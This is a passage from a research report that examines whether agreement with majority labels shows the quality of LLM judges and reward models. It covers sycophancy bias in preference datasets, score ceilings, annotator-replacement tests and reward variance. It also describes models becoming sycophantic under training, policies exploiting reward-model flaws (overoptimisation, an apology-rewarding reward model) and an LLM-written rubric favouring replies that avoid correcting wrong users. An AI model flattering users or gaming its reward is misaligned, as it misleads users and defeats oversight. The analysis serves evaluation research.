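Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three large collections of human choices and found a much weaker tendency to reward models for telling users what they want to hear than the evidence so far might suggest. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices. Chatbot Arena contains visitors' votes on replies to their own messages. Community Alignment, which is meant to capture a range of values, contains choices that people in five countries made among four replies.

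An LLM grader identified the claims in each user's message and judged whether they were valid. It then placed each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they had said. This allowed Bhattacharjee and colleagues to separate warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement, where the reply should have corrected or questioned the claim. Telling someone that their correct sum is correct is agreeable but not sycophantic. They also counted inappropriate pushback, such as disputing a valid claim:

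| Share of pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the other reply agreed inappropriately | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
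| Only the preferred reply pushed back inappropriately | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Only the other reply pushed back inappropriately | 8.5% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. When only one reply agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

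Raters also disliked unwarranted contradiction. In Chatbot Arena, this effect was about twice as large as the preference for unwarranted agreement (4.1 percentage points versus 2.0). Part of raters' apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable objection to being corrected when they are right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well. In that dataset, the more agreeable reply had a 14.5-point advantage when the user made a valid factual claim, but only a 3.4-point advantage when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The gaps in Community Alignment were all small, and raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points, when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

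Chatbot Arena fits the conclusion less well. The agreeable reply's advantage was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones, the largest gap in the main comparison. The conjecture about users rating their own conversations would predict this, since someone who has just told a chatbot that they were right to cut off their sister may not fairly judge a reply that disagrees. However, this is only one category, and an LLM decided which moral claims were invalid. When users with invalid claims seemed open to disagreement, Chatbot Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

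The grader is another source of doubt. It matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, but the limits of that kind of check are the subject of this report. Two other LLMs that graded the preference data agreed with it only moderately on which replies were inappropriate, with kappas of 0.39 and 0.52. All three found a positive overall gap in every dataset, so the direction of the gap seems reliable, but its size is less certain. Random grading errors pull a figure like 55% towards 50%, so the real bias could be somewhat stronger than measured.

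On this evidence, raters' bias toward agreement is real but modest in ordinary preference data. It seems to be stronger when people judge advice about conflicts in which they have taken a side, and weaker or absent in a dataset like Community Alignment. The experiments found larger effects partly because they gave people a clear choice between support and criticism, while most pairs in the datasets did not.

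### What the bias does to a judge

A judge's agreement score may barely reflect whether it favors sycophantic replies. In some Chatbot Arena pairs, exactly one reply agrees inappropriately. A judge that always picked that reply would match the voters on these pairs in 10.9% of all comparisons, while a judge that always rejected it would match them in 8.8%. If the two did equally well on every other pair, the completely sycophantic judge would score about two percentage points higher.

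On a validation set of 300 pairs, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points, so the evaluator couldn't reliably tell which judge had the higher expected score. On Community Alignment, the two would score almost the same. The sycophantic judge gains a small advantage at most from these labels, but they also don't reveal its sycophancy. The evaluator could distinguish the two judges immediately with a separate set of pairs in which the user is known to be wrong.

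The small advantage matters more once a developer trains a model to please the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrated this with LLM judges in place of human labels. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. For each value, an LLM wrote one marking guide that rewarded it and another that rewarded its opposite. In the guide for social harmony, the LLM instructed the judge to favour replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked it to include that.

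They then trained a small Llama model against each guide. After 10 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the two rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The gap grew much less than in the idealised example, but it was still increasing when training stopped. With 20 values chosen at random, some guides raised sycophancy and others lowered it.

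## What a score against noisy labels can and cannot show

Even a panel of raters who don't favor flattery will get some majority labels wrong. The fourth premise, that a judge is better the more often it agrees with the majority, can therefore fail even in the simplest test, with two options and one right rating per item.

### The score ceiling

Call the judge's accuracy a and the majority label's accuracy m. With two options, the judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, percent agreement is

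A = a·m + (1 − a)(1 − m)

For a perfect judge, a is 1 and the formula reduces to A = m. This is the score ceiling, the agreement score that a perfectly correct judge would get against imperfect labels. In the earlier example of three raters who are each right 70% of the time, m is 78.4%, and judges would score as follows:

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with the label |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 50.0% |
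| 60% | 55.7% |
| 70% | 61.4% |
| 80% | 67.0% |
| 90% | 72.7% |
| 100% | 78.4% |

A ten-point gain in accuracy adds only 5.7 points to the score, so good and mediocre judges look more alike than they are. But a better judge still has a higher expected score, as long as mistakes are independent and the labels are right more than half the time.

Now suppose another judge has learned to predict the vote, and matches it 95% of the time whether the vote is right or wrong. It gives the correct rating when it matches a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one, which happens on 0.95 × 0.784 + 0.05 × 0.216 = 75.6% of items. An evaluator who chose by agreement would prefer this judge to the perfect one, which scores only 78.4%, even though this judge is wrong on about a quarter of the items.

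If the evaluator knows m, they can turn the formula round to recover the judge's accuracy from its score:

a = (A + m − 1) / (2m − 1)

With m at 0.784, a judge that scores 70% is right about 85% of the time. The correction also magnifies sampling error. On 300 items, it raises the standard error of a 70% score from about 2.6 points to 4.7. As m approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the score provides almost no information about the judge.

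### How shared errors break the correction

The vote-copying judge gets a corrected accuracy of 129%, which at least warns the evaluator that something is wrong. Milder cases give believable numbers. Without assuming independence, agreement on two-option items is

A = 1 − judge's error rate − label's error rate + 2 × share of items where both are wrong

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, and half of its mistakes are on items whose labels are also wrong. Its score is 100 − 20 − 21.6 + 2 × 10 = 78.4%, the same as a perfect judge's, so the correction puts its accuracy at 100%. Any judge with an accuracy of at least 56.8% gets the same result if half of its mistakes coincide with wrong labels. If its mistakes were independent of the label errors, only 21.6% of them would coincide.

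This can happen without the judge learning from the raters, as long as the same items mislead both. In the earlier mixed test, raters are right 80% of the time on ordinary items and 30% on the misleading fifth, so the majority of three raters is right on 76% of items. A judge with the same accuracy as a rater on each kind of item is right on 70% of items and agrees with the majority label on 71.3%. The correction turns that agreement into an estimated accuracy of 90.9%, instead of the true 70%.

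### Finding out how accurate the labels are

The safest way to estimate m is to check a sample of labels against better evidence. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when someone speaking Tamil on the phone has finished their turn, a listener reviewed 197 clips. The labels were right 99.3% of the time where two sources had agreed on them and 93.5% where the sources had differed, which gives an estimate of 97.1% for the whole test set. A model that scored much higher than 97.1% would be reproducing labelling errors.

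The ceiling hardly matters here, because the best model scored 86.1%, and the correction would raise that only to about 88%. The check also contained errors, since three of the listener's verdicts contradicted all seven labellers, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right.

When better evidence isn't available, evaluators sometimes infer accuracy from how often raters agree. If two equally accurate raters agree on 58% of two-option items and make independent mistakes, each must be right 70% of the time, assuming they do better than chance. Shared errors undermine this inference too. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a more cautious result for raters who tend to be right on the same items. It implies that the accuracy of equally accurate raters can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate, so raters who agree 58% of the time are right at most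 76% of the time. Agreement sets no useful lower limit on accuracy, since raters with the same misconceptions can agree perfectly and be wrong.

A correction based on agreement can make a weak result look strong. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) described an automatic evaluator of travel plans developed at the travel company Trip.com. They recruited 203 travel experts and assigned three to each of 1,468 pairs of plans. Each expert chose one plan, the other or neither. The evaluator matched the majority on 60.29% of the pairs with a clear winner.

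Qu and colleagues then used a three-option version of the formula to adjust for noise. Pairs of experts agreed 71.69% of the time, from which they inferred that an expert is right 83.9% of the time. They concluded that the evaluator is right 68.9% of the time, or about 82% as often as an expert.

But 83.9% is the estimated accuracy of one expert, and the evaluator was scored against the majority vote of three. Under the paper's assumptions, that majority would be right about 96% of the time, and the evaluator's corrected accuracy would be about 62%.

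Qu and colleagues also excluded the pairs for which "neither" won, so a coin toss between the two plans would score 50%. The same calculation would put a coin toss at 66% of the human ceiling. The raw figure of 60.29% gives a better idea of the evaluator's ability than the 82%.

Qu and colleagues checked the noise model by comparing its prediction that all three experts would agree on 59.4% of pairs with the observed 59.0%. This comparison tests very little, because the average agreement between pairs of raters nearly determines how often all three agree. When three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs of raters agrees, and when they are unanimous, all three pairs do. The prediction would have been about right even if the experts had made many of the same mistakes.

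The correction also assumes that each pair of plans has one right rating. Some of the disagreement probably came from pairs with no single right rating, since two experts can reasonably prefer different holidays.

### Beating human agreement

Many evaluators avoid estimating m and instead check whether the judge matches the majority more often than people match each other. A judge with no more ability than the raters will usually pass this test. If the judge and every rater are independently right 70% of the time, they agree this often:

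| Comparison | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Two raters | 58.0% |
| Judge and one rater | 58.0% |
| Judge and the majority of three raters | 61.4% |
| Judge and the majority of eleven raters | 66.9% |
| Rater and a three-rater majority that includes the rater's own vote | 79.0% |

The judge scores 3.4 points higher than the raters only because the majority is a more accurate target than one person. A larger panel increases the gain. Even a judge that was right only 60% of the time would agree with an eleven-rater majority on 58.4% of items, slightly more often than two raters who are each more accurate than the judge agree with each other.

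The last row has the opposite bias. A rater in a panel of three disagrees with the majority only when both others vote the other way, so including the rater's own vote in the majority raises their score from 58% to 79%. Even a perfect judge would score 78.4%, slightly below the rater.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) avoided both biases by comparing both LLM judges and people with individual raters. The study tested 54 LLMs on 1,994 answers from systems that look up documents to answer questions. Each LLM and three human raters compared these answers with reference answers. The human raters marked each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong.

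The test had two stages. To pass the first, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 passed. Han and colleagues then calculated each one's kappa with each rater and took the average. The raters' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Han and colleagues call most of the judges that did well in both stages "human-like", and the four that agreed with the raters unusually often "super-consistent".

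Han and colleagues give two possible explanations for this result. The four models may identify the right rating more reliably than any one person does, or they may follow the most common view and miss subtleties that cause reasonable people to disagree. The researchers say their benchmark can't show which explanation is correct, and suggest testing the models on artificial data with unambiguous answers.

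If the mistakes were independent, the first reading would be correct, because only a more accurate judge could agree with individual raters more often than they agree with each other. The mixed test shows why independence matters. Two raters in that test agree on 66% of items, and a perfect judge agrees with a single rater on 70%, so it would count as more consistent than people. But a judge that always gave the more popular answer would agree with a single rater on 78%, even though it would get every misleading item wrong.

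The four models also lead by very little. Their kappas ranged from 0.804 to 0.813, which is 0.003 to 0.012 above the human figure, and the smallest gap probably comes from a handful of answers. The boundary between the categories is odd too, since Bagel-34b is super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804 while GPT-4.5 is only human-like with 0.806. Han and colleagues set this boundary one standard deviation above the human average, and they estimate that deviation from the kappas of just three pairs of people.

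The ranking by correlation is harder to dismiss. Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, came first with 0.880. The newer gpt-5-chat came 33rd with 0.809, and its kappa was also much lower, at 0.720 against 0.811. It may be worse at this task, which is narrower than what people usually mean when they call one model better than another. It may also have caught omissions that the raters let pass, or given partial credit by a different standard. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, but someone could take the answers on which gpt-5-chat disagreed with all three raters and check them against the references again.

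### Ceilings that leave nobody out

A leave-one-out comparison, which compares each rater with the majority of the others, is easy to get wrong. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to rank AI-generated posters, logos and other graphics on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Five designers judged every pair of images. Nine existing models agreed with the designers' majority 50–54% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, which Zhu and colleagues compared with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%.

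They describe this ceiling as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. Their formula for each pair is

ceiling = votes for the more popular image / 5

This formula counts the designer's own vote. When the five designers split three to two, it gives 60%. In a leave-one-out comparison, each of the three is compared with four others who are tied, and each of the two with four others who side three to one against them. No designer agrees with a clear majority of the others, and counting ties as half a match gives 30%.

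Three-to-two splits made up 46.6% of the pairs, so this changes the result a great deal. Four-to-one splits made up 36.1% and unanimous votes 17.3%. From these shares, one can work out the ceiling properly, and also estimate how the trained model would do against the same groups of four:

| Method | Designer | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 74.1% | 61.1% |
| Leave-one-out, ties count half | 60.2% | about 58% |
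| Leave-one-out, ties dropped | 64.1% | about 61% |

The trained model is about two or three points behind a typical designer, rather than the 13 points given by the published comparison. The smaller gap is less impressive than it sounds, because designers were not much better than chance at predicting their colleagues. The published formula would give five people tossing coins a ceiling of 68.75%, whereas a true leave-one-out comparison, which compares each person with the other four, would give them 50%.

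Zhu and colleagues show with other tests that the designers' choices weren't random. The ceiling is low because the designers agreed only weakly about a matter of taste, and a model that reached it would have learned what this panel tends to like.

Calculating a ceiling and a model's score from the same votes can give misleading results even when the formula is right. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined models that identify emotions in text, using a dataset with about three or four raters per item. With so few votes, the estimated ceiling partly reflects who happened to rate each item, and a model can appear to do better than is possible. To correct this, Inoshita splits the raters into two groups and uses one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the model.

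The estimated share of a model's errors that were unavoidable still ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. The lowest estimate left the model plenty of room to improve, while the highest implied that it had already passed the limit. The only claim that held up in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the model's errors were unavoidable. A ceiling reported without a range therefore deserves some suspicion.

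### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out idea into a formal test of whether an LLM can replace a human rater (an "annotator" in their terms). It works like this:

1. At least three people rate a sample of items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The evaluator sets one rater aside. For each item, the evaluator works out what share of the other raters gave the same rating as the LLM, and what share gave the same rating as the absent rater.
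3. Whoever has the higher share wins the item. If the shares are equal, both win.
4. The evaluator tests whether the LLM's share of wins is significantly higher than the absent rater's share minus an allowance, called ε, for the LLM's lower cost.
5. The evaluator repeats this for each rater, with a stricter standard of significance because there are several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

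Suppose the LLM and the absent rater are equally close to the other raters on 60 of 100 items, the rater is closer on 22, and the LLM is closer on 18. If ties count as wins for both, the LLM wins 78% of items and the rater 82%, a gap of 0.04. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The LLM counts as beating this rater with the larger allowance (p is about 0.007) but not with the smaller one (p is about 0.17), so the same ratings can justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker.

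Making this allowance is defensible as a decision about cost, but it means a pass doesn't show that the LLM is as accurate as the people it replaces. The size of the allowance also largely determines the results. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four LLMs on ten datasets, nearly all the LLMs passed on nearly all the datasets at values above 0.3, and nearly all failed at values below 0.05.

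Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs with the recommended values and simple prompts. Almost all passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on MT-Bench, even with the 0.2 allowance for experts. GPT-4's agreement with the raters had made MT-Bench famous, so this result shows how much the method of comparison matters. However, the MT-Bench sample had only 120 items with about two ratings each, and small samples make the test harder to pass.

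A pass supports using the LLM in place of another rater of the same kind, on the same kind of item, if the user accepts the allowance. This is often what a researcher with 50,000 comments to label needs to know. The test is also fairer than setting the LLM's agreement with the majority beside the level of agreement among humans, because it compares the LLM and the absent rater with the same group of raters.

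The test by Calderon and colleagues still takes the other raters as the standard. They prove that, for items with separate categories, the judge that scores best always gives the majority's rating. Suppose three raters agree on all 100 items but share a false belief that makes them wrong on 20. A judge with the same false belief ties with every rater on every item and passes with any allowance. A perfect judge wins only 80% of items, while each rater wins 100%. It can't show an advantage over any of the three even with the allowance of 0.2, so it fails.

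The test's designers acknowledge that its results depend on the raters. They recommend using experts where possible, and they warn that someone could deliberately pick weak raters to make an LLM look good. They therefore ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed. This can expose careless raters, but not careful raters who share a misconception, because they will agree closely with each other.

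A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and measures whether agreement among the three falls. By default, the LLM passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed when each LLM used its best prompt.

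One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, has answers that are independent of the raters, so it can be used to check whether passing the test goes with being accurate. It contains small photographs of subjects such as cats and trucks, which people identify correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can track accuracy on easy factual items, where raters make few errors and therefore share few.

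Omar and colleagues also simulated a bias that the LLMs shared with the human raters, and the test still rejected nearly all of the LLMs that were less accurate than the raters. That result covers only one kind of bias, at the strengths they tried, and they acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that LLMs share with the raters.

Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that could help when a trusted expert is available. The expert rates a small sample, and the evaluator tests whether the LLM's ratings or a lay rater's are closer to the expert's. This can expose a mistake that the LLM shares with lay raters, as long as the expert doesn't make it too.

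## Whether higher agreement makes a better reward model

Developers use a reward model to train another model, and the quality of that trained model matters more than the reward model's own verdicts. For the fourth premise to hold here too, a reward model that agrees more with the labels should produce a better model. But even if every label were correct, a reward model could match all of them and still be a poor choice for training, because agreement depends only on how it ranks outputs, while training also depends on how far apart it scores them.

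### Order and spacing

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate these two properties. Accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model puts in the right order. Reward variance measures how widely it spreads its scores over the outputs that the model in training is likely to write:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

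Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly half the time, makes a slip half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models might score these outputs as follows:

| Output | How often the model writes it | Reward model A | Reward model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer with a slip | 50% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | −1 | −1 |

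Both rank all three pairs correctly, so both are 100% accurate. But the reward variance is 0.25 for A and only 0.0025 for B, whose range mostly separates gibberish from everything else.

RLHF usually relies on policy gradient methods, which make an output more likely in proportion to how far its score is above average. The correct answer scores 0.5 points above average under A and 0.05 under B. In the simplest version of this training, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, training with B takes ten times as long as training with A to reach the same share of correct answers.

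A third reward model could score the correct answer 1, the slip 0 and gibberish 0.5. It would rank one of the three pairs wrongly, but it would train this model about as fast as A does, because the model almost never writes gibberish. A developer with a limited training budget would do better with it than with the perfectly accurate B.

Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

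(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a hundredfold drop in variance raises the minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. In a simplified setting, they also show that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. Multiplying all the scores by ten isn't an easy way out, because it also multiplies the noise in the training signal, and in their preliminary experiments rescaling didn't change the trends.

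Reward variance also depends on the model being trained. If a weaker model wrote gibberish half the time and correct answers the other half, A and B would work equally well. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every model a developer might want to train.

### Testing accuracy against variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They used the scores of a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, which let them measure accuracy exactly but means that no people judged the results. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own outputs and outputs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made another by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Some of the reward models compared like this:

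| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on Pythia's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM's original scores, even though those scores defined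 the true reward.

The negative correlations are less alarming than they look because they seem to come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Training also lasted only six passes. With longer training, the gains from an imperfect reward model level off sooner and can reverse.

The difference between the two accuracy columns matters more for benchmarks. When reward models were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on Pythia's own outputs, Pythia trained poorly and tended to exploit their errors. Accuracy on a public benchmark is usually closer to the UltraFeedback column, because the benchmark's outputs come from models other than the one being trained.

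High variance doesn't make up for low accuracy either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every language model. It produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not a matching rise in the true reward. The most effective reward model differed between language models.

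Accuracy also treats all errors alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this is a mistake because some errors help training. If a model often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes an excellent one, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can then speed up progress. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do to training. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

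### What benchmark scores predict

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence in favour of human preference tests in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models choose better and worse answers for the same language model, and trained one copy of it on each set of choices. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. Reward models that agreed more often with earlier Chatbot Arena voters tended to produce more popular copies, with a correlation of 0.77. Tests of checkable correctness, such as maths and code, predicted popularity less well. Scores on RewardBench, whose pairs have fixed correct choices, correlated negatively with popularity.

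This shows that agreeing with voters helps to produce a model that voters like, which isn't quite the same as a better model. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final votes for style, the human preference test became slightly less predictive, while the correctness tests did not. They also trained the copies with direct preference optimisation, which uses a fixed set of pairs, so the copies had less opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes than in full RLHF.

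Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that mainly tests correctness. On most of it, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one right answer out of four. They checked the benchmark against best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked.

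For RLHF the picture was very different. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. They also ran the reward models on the human preference test by Frick and colleagues:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with human votes | Trained model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine built from Tulu models | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–63.5% | 59.5–60.7 |
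| Two built from Tulu, trained on unfamiliar prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 61.0–61.1% | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from a Llama model | 69.5–72.6 | 63.2–63.5% | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built from Tulu, made bad on purpose | 6.1–41.4 | 36.2–62.2% | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, barely changed the language model's score, which ended at 54.5. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on RewardBench 2. Without the three bad reward models, the trained model's score has a correlation of −0.72 with RewardBench 2 and −0.29 with agreement with human votes. Most of the negative correlation comes from the Llama-based reward models, which did well on both tests but badly in training. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 made no visible difference to the trained model's score.

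Neither kind of test predicted the results of RLHF, and it mattered more whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. Reward variance could be part of the reason, since it depends on which two models are paired.

A more recent preference test, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), did only a little better. It checks whether a reward model can match the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after RLHF, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older preference datasets. The comparison seems to involve only six reward models, so even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

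Doing well on correctness also doesn't guarantee agreement with voters. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, compared two reward models with human votes on 120 to 376 pairs per subject, leaving out ties. One was a private model that Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, had trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other was a public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B:

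| Subject | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Everyday questions | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Specialist knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The public model has one of the better scores on RewardBench 2 (78.4), yet it predicted the winner on coding questions only slightly more often than chance. Agreement was highest in maths for both models, perhaps because voters can more easily tell which answer is right. The choice of reward model can also change an evaluator's conclusions. When Li and colleagues used each reward model to rank 18 language models on everyday questions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.25.

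### Overoptimisation

Reward model benchmarks measure agreement on a fixed set of outputs, but RLHF changes which outputs a model writes and favours those that the reward model scores too highly. The reward model's score can therefore keep rising while true quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The growth of sycophancy under training is one example. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied overoptimisation in 2023, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it occurs in best-of-N sampling as well as in reinforcement learning.

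A very rare mistake is enough. Suppose one output in a million contains some odd feature that earns it a full point more than any other output, although it is worthless. In the idealised training used earlier for sycophancy, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of such an output by e^β:

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Share of worthless outputs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
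| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

A benchmark of 10,000 ordinary outputs would have a 99% chance of containing none of these. The reward model could agree with people on every item and still ruin the model trained on it. In real training, the model learns only from outputs it writes, and it might never write one this rare. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare outputs hardly affect policy gradient training, but their guarantee requires the outputs to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer.

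The flaws in real reward models are often ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The model being trained kept apologising, which raised its score, until training collapsed. Apologies are often appropriate, so a reward model that scores apologies highly could look sensible on a benchmark.

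Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that explain their reasons before choosing the better answer. The two scored almost the same on three benchmarks, with 74.1% and 74.7% on the first, 87.9% and 88.5% on the second, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the third. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same smaller model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

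Lai and colleagues think the difference lay in the judges' reasons. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, and the other is cold. A judge can correctly choose the sympathetic reply because of its bullets, and a model trained by that judge may learn to write bullets rather than to be kind. On the first benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

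Across the reward models in the study, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained model's performance. Counting a choice as correct only if the reason also matched a reference explanation raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, these figures seem to come from about seven reward models, most of them versions of two Qwen models. Their accuracy on the first benchmark ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which limited how well it could predict performance. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them, so the new measure may partly reflect how closely a reward model's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

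Developers can limit overoptimisation by stopping early or by penalising movement away from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also describes methods that lower the reward where the reward model's estimate is less trustworthy. New human ratings of what the model writes during training can help too. Such ratings would measure what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward-model generalisation gap, which is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the trained model's outputs.

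### Agreement as a first filter

One defense of agreement benchmarks is that they are only meant to weed out bad reward models. Malik and colleagues take roughly this view, calling good benchmark scores necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF. Their results with three deliberately bad reward models support it. The one that scored 41.4 on RewardBench 2 improved the language model less than the decent reward models did, the one that scored 22.1 barely improved it, and the one that scored 6.1 cut its average score from 54.1 to 38.0.

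Filtering with RewardBench 2 is also fast. Running it on a typical reward model with eight billion parameters takes about eight minutes, while each of the 17 training runs took two days on 16 GPUs, so it makes sense to use the benchmark to catch a reward model with reversed preferences before training with it.

In best-of-N sampling, agreement helps predict which reward models will work better, as well as ruling out poor ones. In addition to the 0.87 correlation in RewardBench 2, *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores picked better answers in maths and coding. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose, because picking the best answer only requires ranking the answers correctly. Even so, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models led to overoptimisation on a set of coding problems as the number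 of answers to choose from grew.

Accuracy has some value in RLHF too. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with less change to the original model, and they note that such models are usually harder to exploit.

The evidence doesn't support using the filter to choose among reward models that have already passed it. A strict cut-off of 65 on RewardBench 2 would have kept all three Llama-based reward models and rejected seven of the nine that worked best. Malik and colleagues suggest that developers reuse the data and settings behind a high-scoring reward model to build one from the same family as the model they want to train.

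## When the dissenter is right

The fifth premise is that majority labels still work for outputs beyond what the raters could produce or check. If this is false, an early sign should be a judge that disagrees with the majority label and turns out to be right, but an agreement score would count the disagreement as an error.

Suppose two of three lay raters approve a chatbot's answer about a drug dose, and an LLM judge rejects it. There are four possible explanations:

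1. The judge is wrong. It may have confused milligrams with micrograms.
2. The label is wrong. The raters may have missed a misplaced decimal point.
3. The item is indeterminate. The question may leave out the patient's weight, so that either verdict is reasonable.
4. The judge and the raters answered different questions. The raters may have considered whether the answer was clear, and the judge whether the dose was safe.

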